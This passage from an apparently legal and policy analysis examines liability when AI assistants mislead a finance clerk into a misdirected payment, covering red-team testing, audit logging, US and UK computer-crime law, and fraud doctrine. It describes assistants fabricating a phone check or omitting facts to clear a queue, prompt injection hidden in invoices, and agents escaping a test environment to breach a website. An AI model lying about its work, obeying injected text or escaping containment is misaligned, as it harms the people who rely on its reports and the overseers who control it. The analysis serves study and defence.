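4. Decide in advance what counts as failure, for example a recommendation to approve when nobody has phoned the supplier.
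5. Run the same case with and without the attacker's material, and repeat it.
6. Report how the attacker's action led to the failure, how often it did so, and what would prevent it.

Repeated testing matters because an attack on a model may fail many times before it succeeds. If an attack works 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it never succeeds in 20 independent trials (0.95²⁰). With 60 trials, that chance falls to about 5%.

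The proposal is sensible, but Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined case and offer no evidence that it finds failures other tests miss. It covers only failures that an adversary causes, so a lie told to clear a queue, as in variant C, counts as a "non-security model failure", even though the company loses the money in that case too. The company could run the same test without the attacker's material and still learn whether the objective fails. The objective is easy to state for a supplier's bank account, but much harder for an assistant that advises on policy or medical treatment.

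### Better records and their privacy cost

To notice or explain a failure in daily use, a company needs information that ordinary logs leave out, starting with where each instruction came from. If the record showed that an instruction to treat an account as verified came from an incoming e-mail rather than an employee, software could hold the payment. This would help against prompt injection, but not in variant C, where the instructions are genuine and the assistant makes up the phone check.

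Catching that lie requires a record of the advice that preceded the approval. Software or an auditor could then check the claim that someone phoned the supplier against the company's phone records. For variant D, the company would also need to know what the assistant had read, because its statements are true and look misleading only to someone who knows the fact it left out. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) offers some support for using such evidence. In a simulation of four detector designs, the best one for settings where false alarms are a serious problem analyzed communications and required supporting evidence before confirming an alert. Nobody has yet validated that design on real company logs.

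A company can also check whether the outcome matched the purpose by asking the supplier whether the money arrived. This can reveal a misdirected payment whether a fraudster, a misleading assistant or a colleague's typing error caused it, but only after the money has been sent.

These records would expose a lot about the clerk, because conversations with an assistant can show what a person doesn't know, which checks they would like to skip, and sometimes personal matters they mention in passing. An employer could use the same records to judge performance or to find someone to blame. Insider-threat detection is already intrusive. Google trained Facade on a year of logs of employees' access to documents, databases and internal services, and Facade also uses their meetings and reporting lines.

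False alarms are a further problem. If reviewers in the payment example read the conversation behind every alert, 9,999 of the 10,089 conversations they opened would concern honest payments. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), which models the use of decoys to catch malicious insiders, found that the best threshold for raising an alert depends on how bad it is to miss harm compared with falsely accusing innocent staff. False accusations are especially relevant here because a deceived clerk can easily look like an accomplice.

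A fraudster could also use the records of the assistant's advice to learn which clerks trust it and which arguments persuade them. A company could limit the damage by keeping only the advice that preceded high-risk approvals, such as changes to bank details, and deleting it once the supplier confirms that the money arrived.

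## Does computer-crime law apply?

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who access computers or data that are off limits to them. It will rarely apply when someone deceives a finance clerk into paying the wrong account, because the clerk has permission to use the payment system and the deceiver never enters it.

A person can commit the central offense of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in two ways. Access "without authorization" means entering a computer one has no permission to use. A person who "exceeds authorized access" enters with permission but obtains or alters information they are not entitled to obtain or alter. Victims can also sue, but according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, they must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer (in practice,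 almost any computer on the internet) in one of these two ways, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

### The sergeant and the license plate

The leading case on permission is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). According to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases, Georgia police sergeant Nathan Van Buren asked a man named Albo for a loan, falsely claiming he needed more than $15,000 for his son's medical bills. Albo recorded the request and took it to the sheriff's office. The FBI then set up a sting in which Albo offered Van Buren about $5,000 to search the state's license-plate database, supposedly to find out whether a certain woman was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with a valid login, although department policy allowed such searches only for police work.

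A jury convicted Van Buren of exceeding authorized access, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction 6–3. The dispute was largely about the word "so" in the act's definition, which covers information that a person "is not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to include the circumstances in which the information was obtained, which would make it an offense to run a search in exchange for a bribe. The majority took it to mean "by using a computer that one is authorized to access". Van Buren was entitled to get license-plate records from the database he searched, so his reason for searching didn't matter.

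Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot access a computer system, and either can or cannot access certain areas within it. According to SCOTUSblog, this means the first of the act's two phrases protects whole computers from outsiders, and the second protects files, folders and databases from people who are allowed to use the computer.

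Justice Thomas argued in dissent that property law normally takes purpose into account. A valet, for example, may take a car to park it but not for a joyride.

The majority left open whether a gate must be a technical control, such as a password, or can also be a written rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the footnote on this point "a bit odd", since most of the opinion seems to require a technical limit. But the majority refused to let the government turn a rule about purpose into a rule about access by rewording it. An employer therefore can't make misuse a federal crime just by writing that employees may not "access" records for personal reasons.

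In the clerk's case, the colleague, the clerk and the assistant all stayed within their permissions, so all their access was authorized. In variant A, the fraudster only sent messages. The CFAA has a separate offense for accessing a computer with intent to defraud, but that also requires access without authorization or beyond it. In the other variants, the assistant gave bad or dishonest advice but accessed only what it was allowed to.

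The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would apply if the clerk used a colleague's password to open payroll files that the clerk was not authorized to see. It would not apply if the clerk looked up suppliers' bank details as part of the job and then sold them. In Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Act when he took money to look up a license plate in a database he was authorized to use. The Act also would not apply to an agent that exported a whole database when its user wanted a summary of recent records, provided the agent's credential covered exports.

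### Amazon v. Perplexity

Van Buren clearly ran the search himself, but when an AI agent acts for someone, courts may first have to decide who accessed the computer.

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can log into a user's Amazon account and shop. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant send an identifying label that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

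On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. Her central finding, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, was that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy data it had collected there.

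The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which involved a company that accessed Facebook with its users' consent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the company also needed Facebook's permission once Facebook had objected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied this rule to AI agents. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on March 17, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

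On August 4, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court first found that Perplexity's own computers do not communicate with Amazon's. The browser on the user's computer requests each page from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions on what to do next.

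The court then asked whether Perplexity enters Amazon's computers through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and the court found that the person using it was the customer. The California claim failed for the same reason.

The court supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule matters even in a lawsuit between companies because the same words define both the civil claim and the crime. If Perplexity were the one gaining unauthorized access, customers who asked it to shop might be accomplices.

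The decision did not overrule *Power Ventures*. In that 2016 case, the court assumed that the company had accessed Facebook and mostly analyzed whether it had permission. The rule that a user's consent is not enough could therefore still apply in a case where the AI company itself accesses the site.

Several questions remain open:

- **Permission and loss.** ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had shown enough loss.
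- **Control.** The court did not decide whether a company with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the site.
- **Other claims.** Perplexity might still be liable under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass, and the ruling left Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms of service.

Control is the most pressing question because the ruling depended on where the software runs. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) notes that agents increasingly run on their developers' computers, as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent does. When an agent runs there, the same purchase for the same customer could count as access by the developer.

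Wu would instead ask who the agent was acting for. An agent doing what its user asked would inherit the user's permission, unless the website could show that the developer had used the session for its own purposes. This test fits most people's idea of responsibility better than one based on where the server is. But it brings back the question of purpose, which *Van Buren* had largely removed from the CFAA, and a website usually can't see what the user asked for. Wu acknowledges this difficulty and expects the website's own records and evidence obtained in the lawsuit to show who the agent was serving. That may work for a developer that harvests data on a large scale, but less well for a single harmful action that looks like an ordinary purchase.

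On September 10, the Ninth Circuit left the August ruling in place, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers were doing. The accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it, because the August ruling depended on how those servers work. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law.

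### When nobody meant to break in

If it is the customer who accesses the website, the customer may also be to blame when an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, a commentary on the ruling, warns that websites now know whom to sue. The court doubted that Congress meant to make criminals of people who shop with such an agent, but that does not rule out civil claims against them.

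A customer who never intended the intrusion would have a good defense, since the CFAA covers only intentional access, and the developer might have the same one. Techdirt discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Although this was a breach by any ordinary definition, most commentators doubted that it violated the CFAA, partly because no human had decided to break in. Techdirt argues that a developer could still be liable for how it sets up such a test, although intent would be hard to prove.

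The same problem would arise in variant C, where an assistant lies to finish its task. Even if the assistant also opened a forbidden file, prosecutors would have to find a person who intended it to do so.

### Is prompt injection unauthorized access?

Prompt injection does involve an attacker with bad intent, who writes text for someone else's AI agent to obey. It is less clear that the attacker accesses anything. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student essay in the *Cornell Policy Review*, argues that the CFAA leaves a gap here. The attacker puts the text in their own web page or e-mail, and the agent reads it with valid permission, so nobody has bypassed an access restriction.

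Three further points support this view. An attacker who deceives a clerk into sending out records has not accessed the company's computer, and deceiving the clerk's software looks similar. The rule of lenity also favors the defendant in doubtful cases. Finally, a broad rule could cover harmless text that few people would want to treat as hacking, such as the opening sentence of Khanna's essay, which tells any AI that reads it to find the article insightful.

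The best argument for applying computer-crime law is the comparison with SQL injection, which also uses a form that anyone may fill in. Khanna cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's view that such an attack is still unauthorized, because it abuses the form's intended function and violates shared norms about how people may get information from a server. Similarly, a company that lets an AI agent read incoming mail has not invited the senders to give it instructions.

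The *Perplexity* ruling may help this argument, although the court was not considering attackers. If an agent is only a tool, a court has to decide who was using it when the harm occurred. An attacker who makes an agent copy confidential files to an outside address is arguably the person using it at that moment. A defendant could answer that the court looked at who was using the browser and its login, and that the customer was still the one using both.

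Prosecutors might do better with a different part of the CFAA, which punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. This offense does not require the attacker to access the computer. Khanna doubts that ordinary language in a document counts, but "information" is a broad word, and the act defines damage to include harm to the integrity of data. An injection that makes an agent delete backups would fit quite well, but one that makes an agent advise a clerk to make a payment would fit badly, because the data stays intact and the clerk decides whether to pay.

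Khanna proposes extending "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone makes an authorized system act outside its user's aims. That would close the gap, but courts would have to work out what the user's aims were. Khanna also proposes a duty for deployers to take reasonable precautions, which seems easier to apply. One precedent is the Federal Trade Commission's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess, which had failed to protect its customers against attacks such as SQL injection.

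### The British approach

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader in two ways. First, a person can commit the section 1 offense without entering the computer or obtaining anything. It is enough to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows it. Second, access is unauthorized if the person neither controls access of that kind nor has the consent of someone who does.

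In 1999, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, interpreted these words in a case about extraditing a man named Allison to the United States. An American Express employee in Florida could open any customer's account on her computer, but her employer had authorized her to open only those assigned to her. She allegedly opened other accounts and passed the details to Allison and other people, who used them to forge cards and withdraw about $1 million from cash machines.

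A lower court had reasoned that the employee committed no offense under the act because she was entitled to access data of that kind. The House of Lords disagreed, holding that permission to view some accounts does not extend to similar ones. An employer's instructions can therefore limit access in Britain even where the software does not. Van Buren could well have been convicted there, depending on how the police force had defined a sergeant's authority.

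The Lords also discussed an earlier case in which two police officers had asked a computer operator to look up car records for private reasons. They thought the officers had probably committed no offense under section 1, because the operator was authorized to answer such requests. The clerk's situation is similar. A person who gets an authorized employee to use a computer for a bad purpose may commit no offense even under the broader British law.

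The British result may change when an AI agent replaces the human operator, because the attacker's text then causes a computer to perform a function with no human decision in between.

| What happens | US law on access | UK law on access |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk uses a colleague's password to open payroll files | Offense | Offense |
| A clerk opens files that the software allows but the employer forbids | Unsettled, since a written rule may not be a gate | Offense, if the clerk knows |
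| A clerk looks up a supplier's details to sell them | No offense if the clerk may view them | Depends on how the employer defined the clerk's authority |
| A stranger deceives a clerk into paying | No offense | Probably no offense |
| A stranger's hidden text makes an agent send out records | Disputed | Probably an offense |

### Should the law reach further?

If Congress broadened US hacking law to cover more of what it misses, it could also criminalize ordinary computer use. The Supreme Court's main practical argument in *Van Buren* was that a broad reading of the law would attach criminal penalties to a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". Under that reading, an employee who reads the news on a work computer against company policy would be committing a federal crime. Website operators could also create crimes by changing their terms of service, which almost nobody reads.

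The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, thinks people should not have to research whether they may visit each website. But he also notes that Amazon had clearly said it did not want these agents, and he thinks server owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors. He expects them to claim more of that power than they need.

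Britain's experience suggests that a broader law need not criminalize every bored office worker. Workers have some protection because the law requires that they know their access is unauthorized, though they also depend on prosecutors' restraint. But broadening the US law to match would do little to cover the case of the deceived clerk, who neither opened a forbidden file nor knowingly broke a rule. To cover that case, an access law would have to make permission depend on whether the user had been told the truth, which would make an honest employee acting on a false invoice an unauthorized user.

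The narrow reading therefore seems right. Laws about access work best when people can tell in advance where the boundary is and a court can tell who crossed it. Other laws can regulate what people do inside the boundary. HIPAA, for example, limits the reasons for opening a patient's record. Contracts can also set such limits. LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop the data company hiQ from copying public profiles, but it later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, according to Ropes & Gray. But a contract gives the clerk's employer no claim against a stranger who never agreed to it, so the employer would have to rely on fraud laws.

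## Does fraud law apply, even if no human lied?

Fraud law suits the deceived clerk's case much better than hacking law because it deals with transactions the victim agreed to. Nobody has to show that the fraudster entered a forbidden system. If the fraudster obtained the clerk's consent by lying, the victim can usually cancel the transaction or claim damages. But fraud normally requires a person who knowingly lied, and there may be no such person when an AI assistant makes up a phone check by itself.

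To win a civil fraud case in the United States, a victim generally has to prove five elements:

1. The defendant made a false statement about a fact that mattered to the decision.
2. The defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Lawyers call this scienter.
3. The defendant intended the victim to rely on it.
4. The victim did rely on it, with justification.
5. The victim suffered a loss as a result.

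English law calls this claim deceit and requires much the same. Criminal law can apply more broadly. Under the UK's *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain or expose someone else to a loss, even if nobody believes the lie and nobody gains or loses money.

### What the victim agreed to

A lie can concern what someone is agreeing to or only their reasons for agreeing. Suppose a colleague gives the clerk a document to sign and calls it a delivery receipt, but it commits the company to repay a stranger's loan. If the clerk had no reasonable chance to find out what the document was, the company never agreed to guarantee the loan. Lawyers call this fraud in the factum, and it makes the guarantee void, meaning it never had any legal effect.

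If a false story about the supplier leads a clerk to approve a new bank account, the clerk still knows what the approval does and intends to give it. This is fraud in the inducement. Because the clerk consented, the transaction is only voidable, so it stands unless the victim chooses to cancel it.

The difference matters most to people outside the original sale. A fraudster might trick a company into selling him a van, then resell it to an innocent buyer. If the first sale was void, the fraudster never owned the van, so the company can recover it. If the sale was voidable and the company had not canceled it before the resale, the innocent buyer normally keeps the van. That seems a fair way to divide the risk, since the company at least had a chance to check the fraudster's story.

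Persuasion by an AI will mostly produce voidable transactions, because it changes people's reasons for agreeing. Even a manager who signs a contract after reading only an assistant's false summary will usually have made a valid contract, because the manager could have read the contract itself. Impersonation is more likely to make a contract void. English courts have sometimes held a written contract with an impostor void because the victim meant to deal only with the person whose name the impostor used.

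### Lies told to software

Under section 2(5) of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006*, a person can make a representation by submitting it "to any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", whether or not a human is involved. If an AI agent replaces a clerk, a fraudster therefore can't use the defense that nobody was deceived. The Act's official notes give the example of entering a number into a card-payment machine. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had thought the provision unnecessary, although it was unclear at the time whether anyone could make a representation to a machine.

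A fraudster who emails a forged letter to an agent that updates bank details automatically is therefore in the same position as one who sends it to a clerk. Prompt injection is harder to treat as a false representation, because an instruction such as "mark this account as verified" is neither true nor false. But a representation can be implied. According to the notes, someone who misuses a credit card falsely represents that they have authority to use it. A prosecutor could argue that someone who hides an instruction in an invoice likewise pretends to have authority over the agent. This argument looks sound, though it would be weaker if the text did not appear to come from anyone in particular.

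Section 2(5) covers lies told to machines but not lies told by them. The offense still requires a person who makes the representation dishonestly.

The US wire-fraud statute has no matching provision, and a recent case shows how a defendant can benefit from having dealt only with software. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes the prosecution of Avraham Eisenberg, who traded on Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform that lent money automatically. In October 2022, Eisenberg raised the value of his position on Mango by buying large amounts of the platform's token elsewhere. He then borrowed more than $100 million against that position, nearly everything the platform held. A jury convicted him of wire fraud, but in May 2025 the judge acquitted him of that charge.

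The judge found that Eisenberg had told the software nothing false, not that software cannot be deceived. Mango had no rule against manipulation and no formal requirement to repay, and Mango itself measured the value of the collateral. Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argue that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's code was no different from the software banks use to approve loans. Basis Desk's *Judge Acquits MIT Brothers in $25M MEV Wire Fraud Case* (2026), an AI-generated news report, describes another acquittal, in November 2026, also for lack of a material misrepresentation.

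These cases give companies a reason to write down what a person must confirm before an agent pays them. A fraudster has made a false statement if the rules require the sender to confirm that the account belongs to the supplier and he does so, but he may not have made one if the agent pays any invoice in the right format.

### How the four variants fare

| Element | A: fraudster uses the AI | B: deployer sets a target | C: AI lies unprompted | D: only true statements |
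|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Yes | Often | Yes | Possibly, as a half-truth |
| Scienter | The fraudster has it | Only if someone at the deployer knew or was reckless | Probably no human has it | Depends on who is behind the advice |
| Intent to induce reliance | Yes | Depends on the instructions | Probably no human has it | Depends on who is behind the advice |
| Justified reliance | Usually | Usually | Usually | Weaker if the missing fact was on the screen |
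| Loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Variant A is ordinary fraud. The fraudster may never have seen the sentence that persuaded the clerk, but they set up the assistant to pose as the supplier and intended the clerk to believe it. The clerk's carelessness does not usually defeat the claim, though ignoring an obvious warning might.

Even when a human lies, the federal wire-fraud statute doesn't apply if the victim loses something other than property. WilmerHale explains that the Supreme Court limited the statute to traditional property interests in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023). The statute easily covers the clerk's payment, but probably not a lie that only persuades an official to adopt a policy.

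The victim might also want to sue the company that built the fraudster's AI, since the company is easier to find than the fraudster. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. It was issued by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement compares the developer of a misused system to a knife manufacturer, who is not normally liable for a stabbing. The developer could be liable if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. That exception may become important for voice-cloning services, whose developers know that criminals use voice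 cloning to impersonate executives.

In variant B, the clerk's employer could hardly bring a fraud claim, because it both set the cost target and lost the money. The question arises when a company uses its assistant to deal with outsiders. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, for example, a chatbot presented as a bank's service led customers to choose the worse of two funds. If a real bank's managers had told the chatbot to hide the fees, they would have committed ordinary fraud. If they had only set a sales target, the case would depend on what they knew about how the chatbot was meeting it.

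Managers can't always avoid liability by staying ignorant of what their AI agents do. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that US courts treat willful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of facts that would reveal wrongdoing, as a form of knowledge. The law firm was writing about agents that break into computers, but the same reasoning should apply to agents that mislead customers. In either case, ignoring warnings or disabling safety controls would count against a company.

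This rule gives companies some reason to avoid investigating their own AI systems, up to the point where a court would call the avoidance deliberate. A bank that tests its chatbot, finds misleading advice and leaves it running gives a plaintiff good evidence of scienter, while a bank that never thought of testing is merely careless.

Variant C has a false statement, a clerk who relied on it and a loss, but no obvious person with scienter. According to Freshfields, the UKJT's view is that a chatbot's false statement can amount to deceit only if the developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. Here the employer wanted an accurate answer, and the developer knew nothing about the supplier or the phone call.

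A fraud claim has the best chance if it is based on recklessness. A person who makes a statement without caring whether it is true can be liable for fraud. If a developer had seen its assistant report phone checks it never made and still marketed it for approving payments, a court might find that the developer did not care whether the assistant's reports were true. Knowing only that language models in general make mistakes should not be enough, since nearly every company with a chatbot would then be committing fraud.

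### When every statement is true

In variant D, the assistant does not mention that the new account is in another company's name. Courts have long treated some true statements as fraudulent because of what they leave out. Someone with no duty to speak can usually stay silent, but if they do speak, they must not mislead by telling only part of the truth. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners*, a 2024 securities case, the US Supreme Court illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. The child tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert, but not by saying nothing.

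The assistant's answer is also a half-truth. The clerk asked whether the change looked right, so listing only reassuring facts implied that the assistant had found no important evidence against it. The claim is even easier to make under the *Fraud Act 2006*, which treats a misleading statement as false even if every word is accurate, as long as the speaker knows it could mislead. So the lack of a literal lie does not usually prevent a claim.

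Under the half-truth doctrine, however, the victim must still prove scienter. A fraudster who told the assistant to leave out the account holder's name is liable, but if the assistant left it out to clear its queue, the victim faces the same gap as in variant C.

Two older doctrines don't require a false statement, but neither fits the clerk's case. One is *undue influence*, which lets a court cancel a transaction when someone abused a position of trust or dominance to obtain it. It might help a lonely person whose AI companion talks them into an expensive subscription. But a clerk checking an invoice at work has a different kind of relationship with an AI office assistant, and the money did not go to the company that runs the assistant.

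*Unconscionability* lets a court refuse to enforce a contract that is grossly unfair, usually when the weaker party also had no meaningful choice. The supplier's contract and the price on the invoice are both fair, and only the account number is wrong. The doctrine is also mainly a defense against having to perform a contract, while the company wants back money it has already paid.

### Replacing the missing intent

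One solution is to stop looking for intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that courts already deal with entities that have no single human mind, such as corporations. They propose that where a rule requires intent, the law should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly, they would hold the people who design, maintain and deploy an AI liable for failing to take reasonable care.

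Courts usually protect speakers who did not know they were doing wrong, because people who fear punishment for an honest mistake may stop saying useful things. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to an AI program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They conclude that companies should not get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human.

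The objection is that a developer liable for every false statement might stop its assistant from commenting on payments at all, even when it would have caught a fraud. Requiring only reasonable care reduces this problem, but then the claim is negligence, and calling it fraud would be unfair to a company whose staff knew nothing. The label matters because fraud can lead to punitive damages and defeat contract terms that limit liability. The care requirement is therefore the better part of the proposal, and presuming intent adds little except where a rule requires intent.

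Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take the opposite view. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies, and propose a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional. The AI would not become a legal person, but courts could, in Jones Walker's summary of the argument, attribute its conduct to a developer, deployer or user. This approach would suit a case like the British test of July 2026, where the agent's recorded reasoning included a plan to deceive. But a court that found such an intention in the software would still need a reason to hold a particular company responsible for it.

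Under agency law, an employer can be liable for a fraud that a human employee commits on the job, even if the employer knew nothing about it. Contract law already allows software to bind companies in a similar way. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which two electronic agents can form a contract that no human has reviewed.

But the word "agent" is misleading here. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) notes that an agent in law is part of a fiduciary relationship, one based on trust and loyalty, while an AI agent is software. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that, on the UKJT's reading of English law, nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does because an AI is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully, but this does not apply in variant C, where the clerk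 did nothing wrong.

Alston & Bird describe a recent California law under which a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI cannot avoid civil liability solely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The victim must still prove the elements of a claim, including scienter where it is required, so the law helps most with claims that don't require it.

### The airline's chatbot

Negligent misrepresentation is such a claim, and a small Canadian case shows how it works. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline did not allow this, as another page on its website stated. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied in time, but did not get the reduced fare.

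In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia required Moffatt to prove a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. He did not have to prove that anyone knew the statement was false. The tribunal called Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's information "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

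The decision is sensible but has little authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level ruling that analyzed the problem "rather superficially". Air Canada was not represented by a lawyer and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. According to Enyo Law, no court in England has decided whether an AI can make a statement on behalf of a person. The UKJT thinks a company may be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it, adopts the chatbot's statements, or implies that they are correct.

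The clerk's employer would have a harder case than Moffatt, who was a customer of the company that deployed the chatbot. The employer itself deployed the assistant, so it would have to sue the developer. Its contract with the developer probably limits what it can recover, and the UKJT expects contracts to settle most disputes of this kind. If no contract term decides the matter, the employer has a better case in variant C than in variant B, because a clerk who was told that someone had already phoned the supplier relied on the assistant more reasonably than one who let it talk them out of phoning.

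The UKJT is fairly optimistic about such claims. It says a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Careless users and developers of specialized tools are more exposed than companies that build general-purpose models, which can't foresee every use. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* notes that a deployer that has to compensate a victim may be able to recover part of the money from the developer. The UKJT's statement is not law, but according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, English judges have adopted its earlier statements.

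Foreseeability should become easier to prove as incidents accumulate. In Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, legal experts make this point about AI agents that hack. In 2023, the developer of an invoice assistant could perhaps have argued that it was unforeseeable that the assistant would make up a phone check, but that argument would be much less convincing after the British test.

### Consumer law and defective products

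Consumer-protection law avoids the problem of intent more directly. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important, even if the company did not mean to. Omissions count as well as lies, so the rule covers variant D. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains similar rules, in force since April 2025. These laws are probably the best tools against a shopping or banking assistant that misleads thousands of people to meet a sales target.

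They are much less useful to the clerk's employer, since they mainly protect people who buy for themselves rather than for a business. Victims also can't sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act and depend on the agency to take up their case, though many state laws let consumers sue.

Product liability treats the lie as a defect, so the victim would have to prove only that the assistant was defective and caused the harm, not what anyone knew. Ayres and Balkin think the comparison to a defective product fits because a language model is something a company designs, not an author who should have checked the facts. To decide whether a design is defective, US courts often weigh the product's risks against its usefulness. They might ask, for example, whether the developer could cheaply have stopped the assistant from reporting a phone call that wasn't in the company's phone records.

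Strict product liability is hard to apply here because it mainly covers injury and damage to property, and the clerk's employer has lost only money. In the UK, it also generally applies to AI only when the AI is built into a physical product, such as a robot, according to Enyo Law, although the Law Commission is reviewing the rules. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* notes that the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by December 9, 2026, classifies software and AI as products. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would still not cover a misdirected payment.

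None of these routes deters an assistant from lying. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey the laws that would bind a human in their place. An agent built this way would refuse to report a call that nobody made, because a human who knowingly made such a report could be committing fraud. But the agent would have to recognize its own statement as false and misleading, which is easier for an invented call than for an omitted detail.

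### Lawful trades with an unlawful purpose

Financial law has dealt for decades with harm done entirely through permitted actions. In open-market manipulation, a trader moves a price by making real trades, without lying to anyone. *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (Fletcher, 2019), which summarizes a 2018 law-review article, gives examples such as placing very large orders just before the market closes. Each order is lawful by itself, but US regulators have argued that the trader's purpose makes them unlawful. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2022) accepted that in some cases scienter (a culpable state of mind) is "the only factor that distinguishes legitimate trading from improper manipulation".

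In October 2017, for example, a fund run by Neil Phillips, a British hedge-fund manager, paid about $2 million for an option on the South African rand. The option would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 rand at any time before January 2, 2018. The dollar fell as low as 12.52 rand on December 18 and then recovered.

At about 2 a.m. on December 26, when European and American markets were closed for the holiday, Phillips told a banker in Singapore to sell dollars for rand. He started with $25 million, then added $50 million, $200 million, and batches of $100 million. In less than an hour he had sold $725 million and moved the rate only 0.6%, from about 12.58 to 12.499. He then told the banker to stop and asked for proof of the price.

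In *United States v. Phillips* (2025), the Second Circuit upheld Phillips's conviction for commodities fraud, even though anyone may sell dollars for rand and every sale was genuine. Phillips had written that his aim was to "trade thru" 12.50, and the theory was that he had traded to deceive the other side of the option into paying. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the exchange rate was artificial. The Supreme Court later declined to hear his case, according to The Full FX's *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*.

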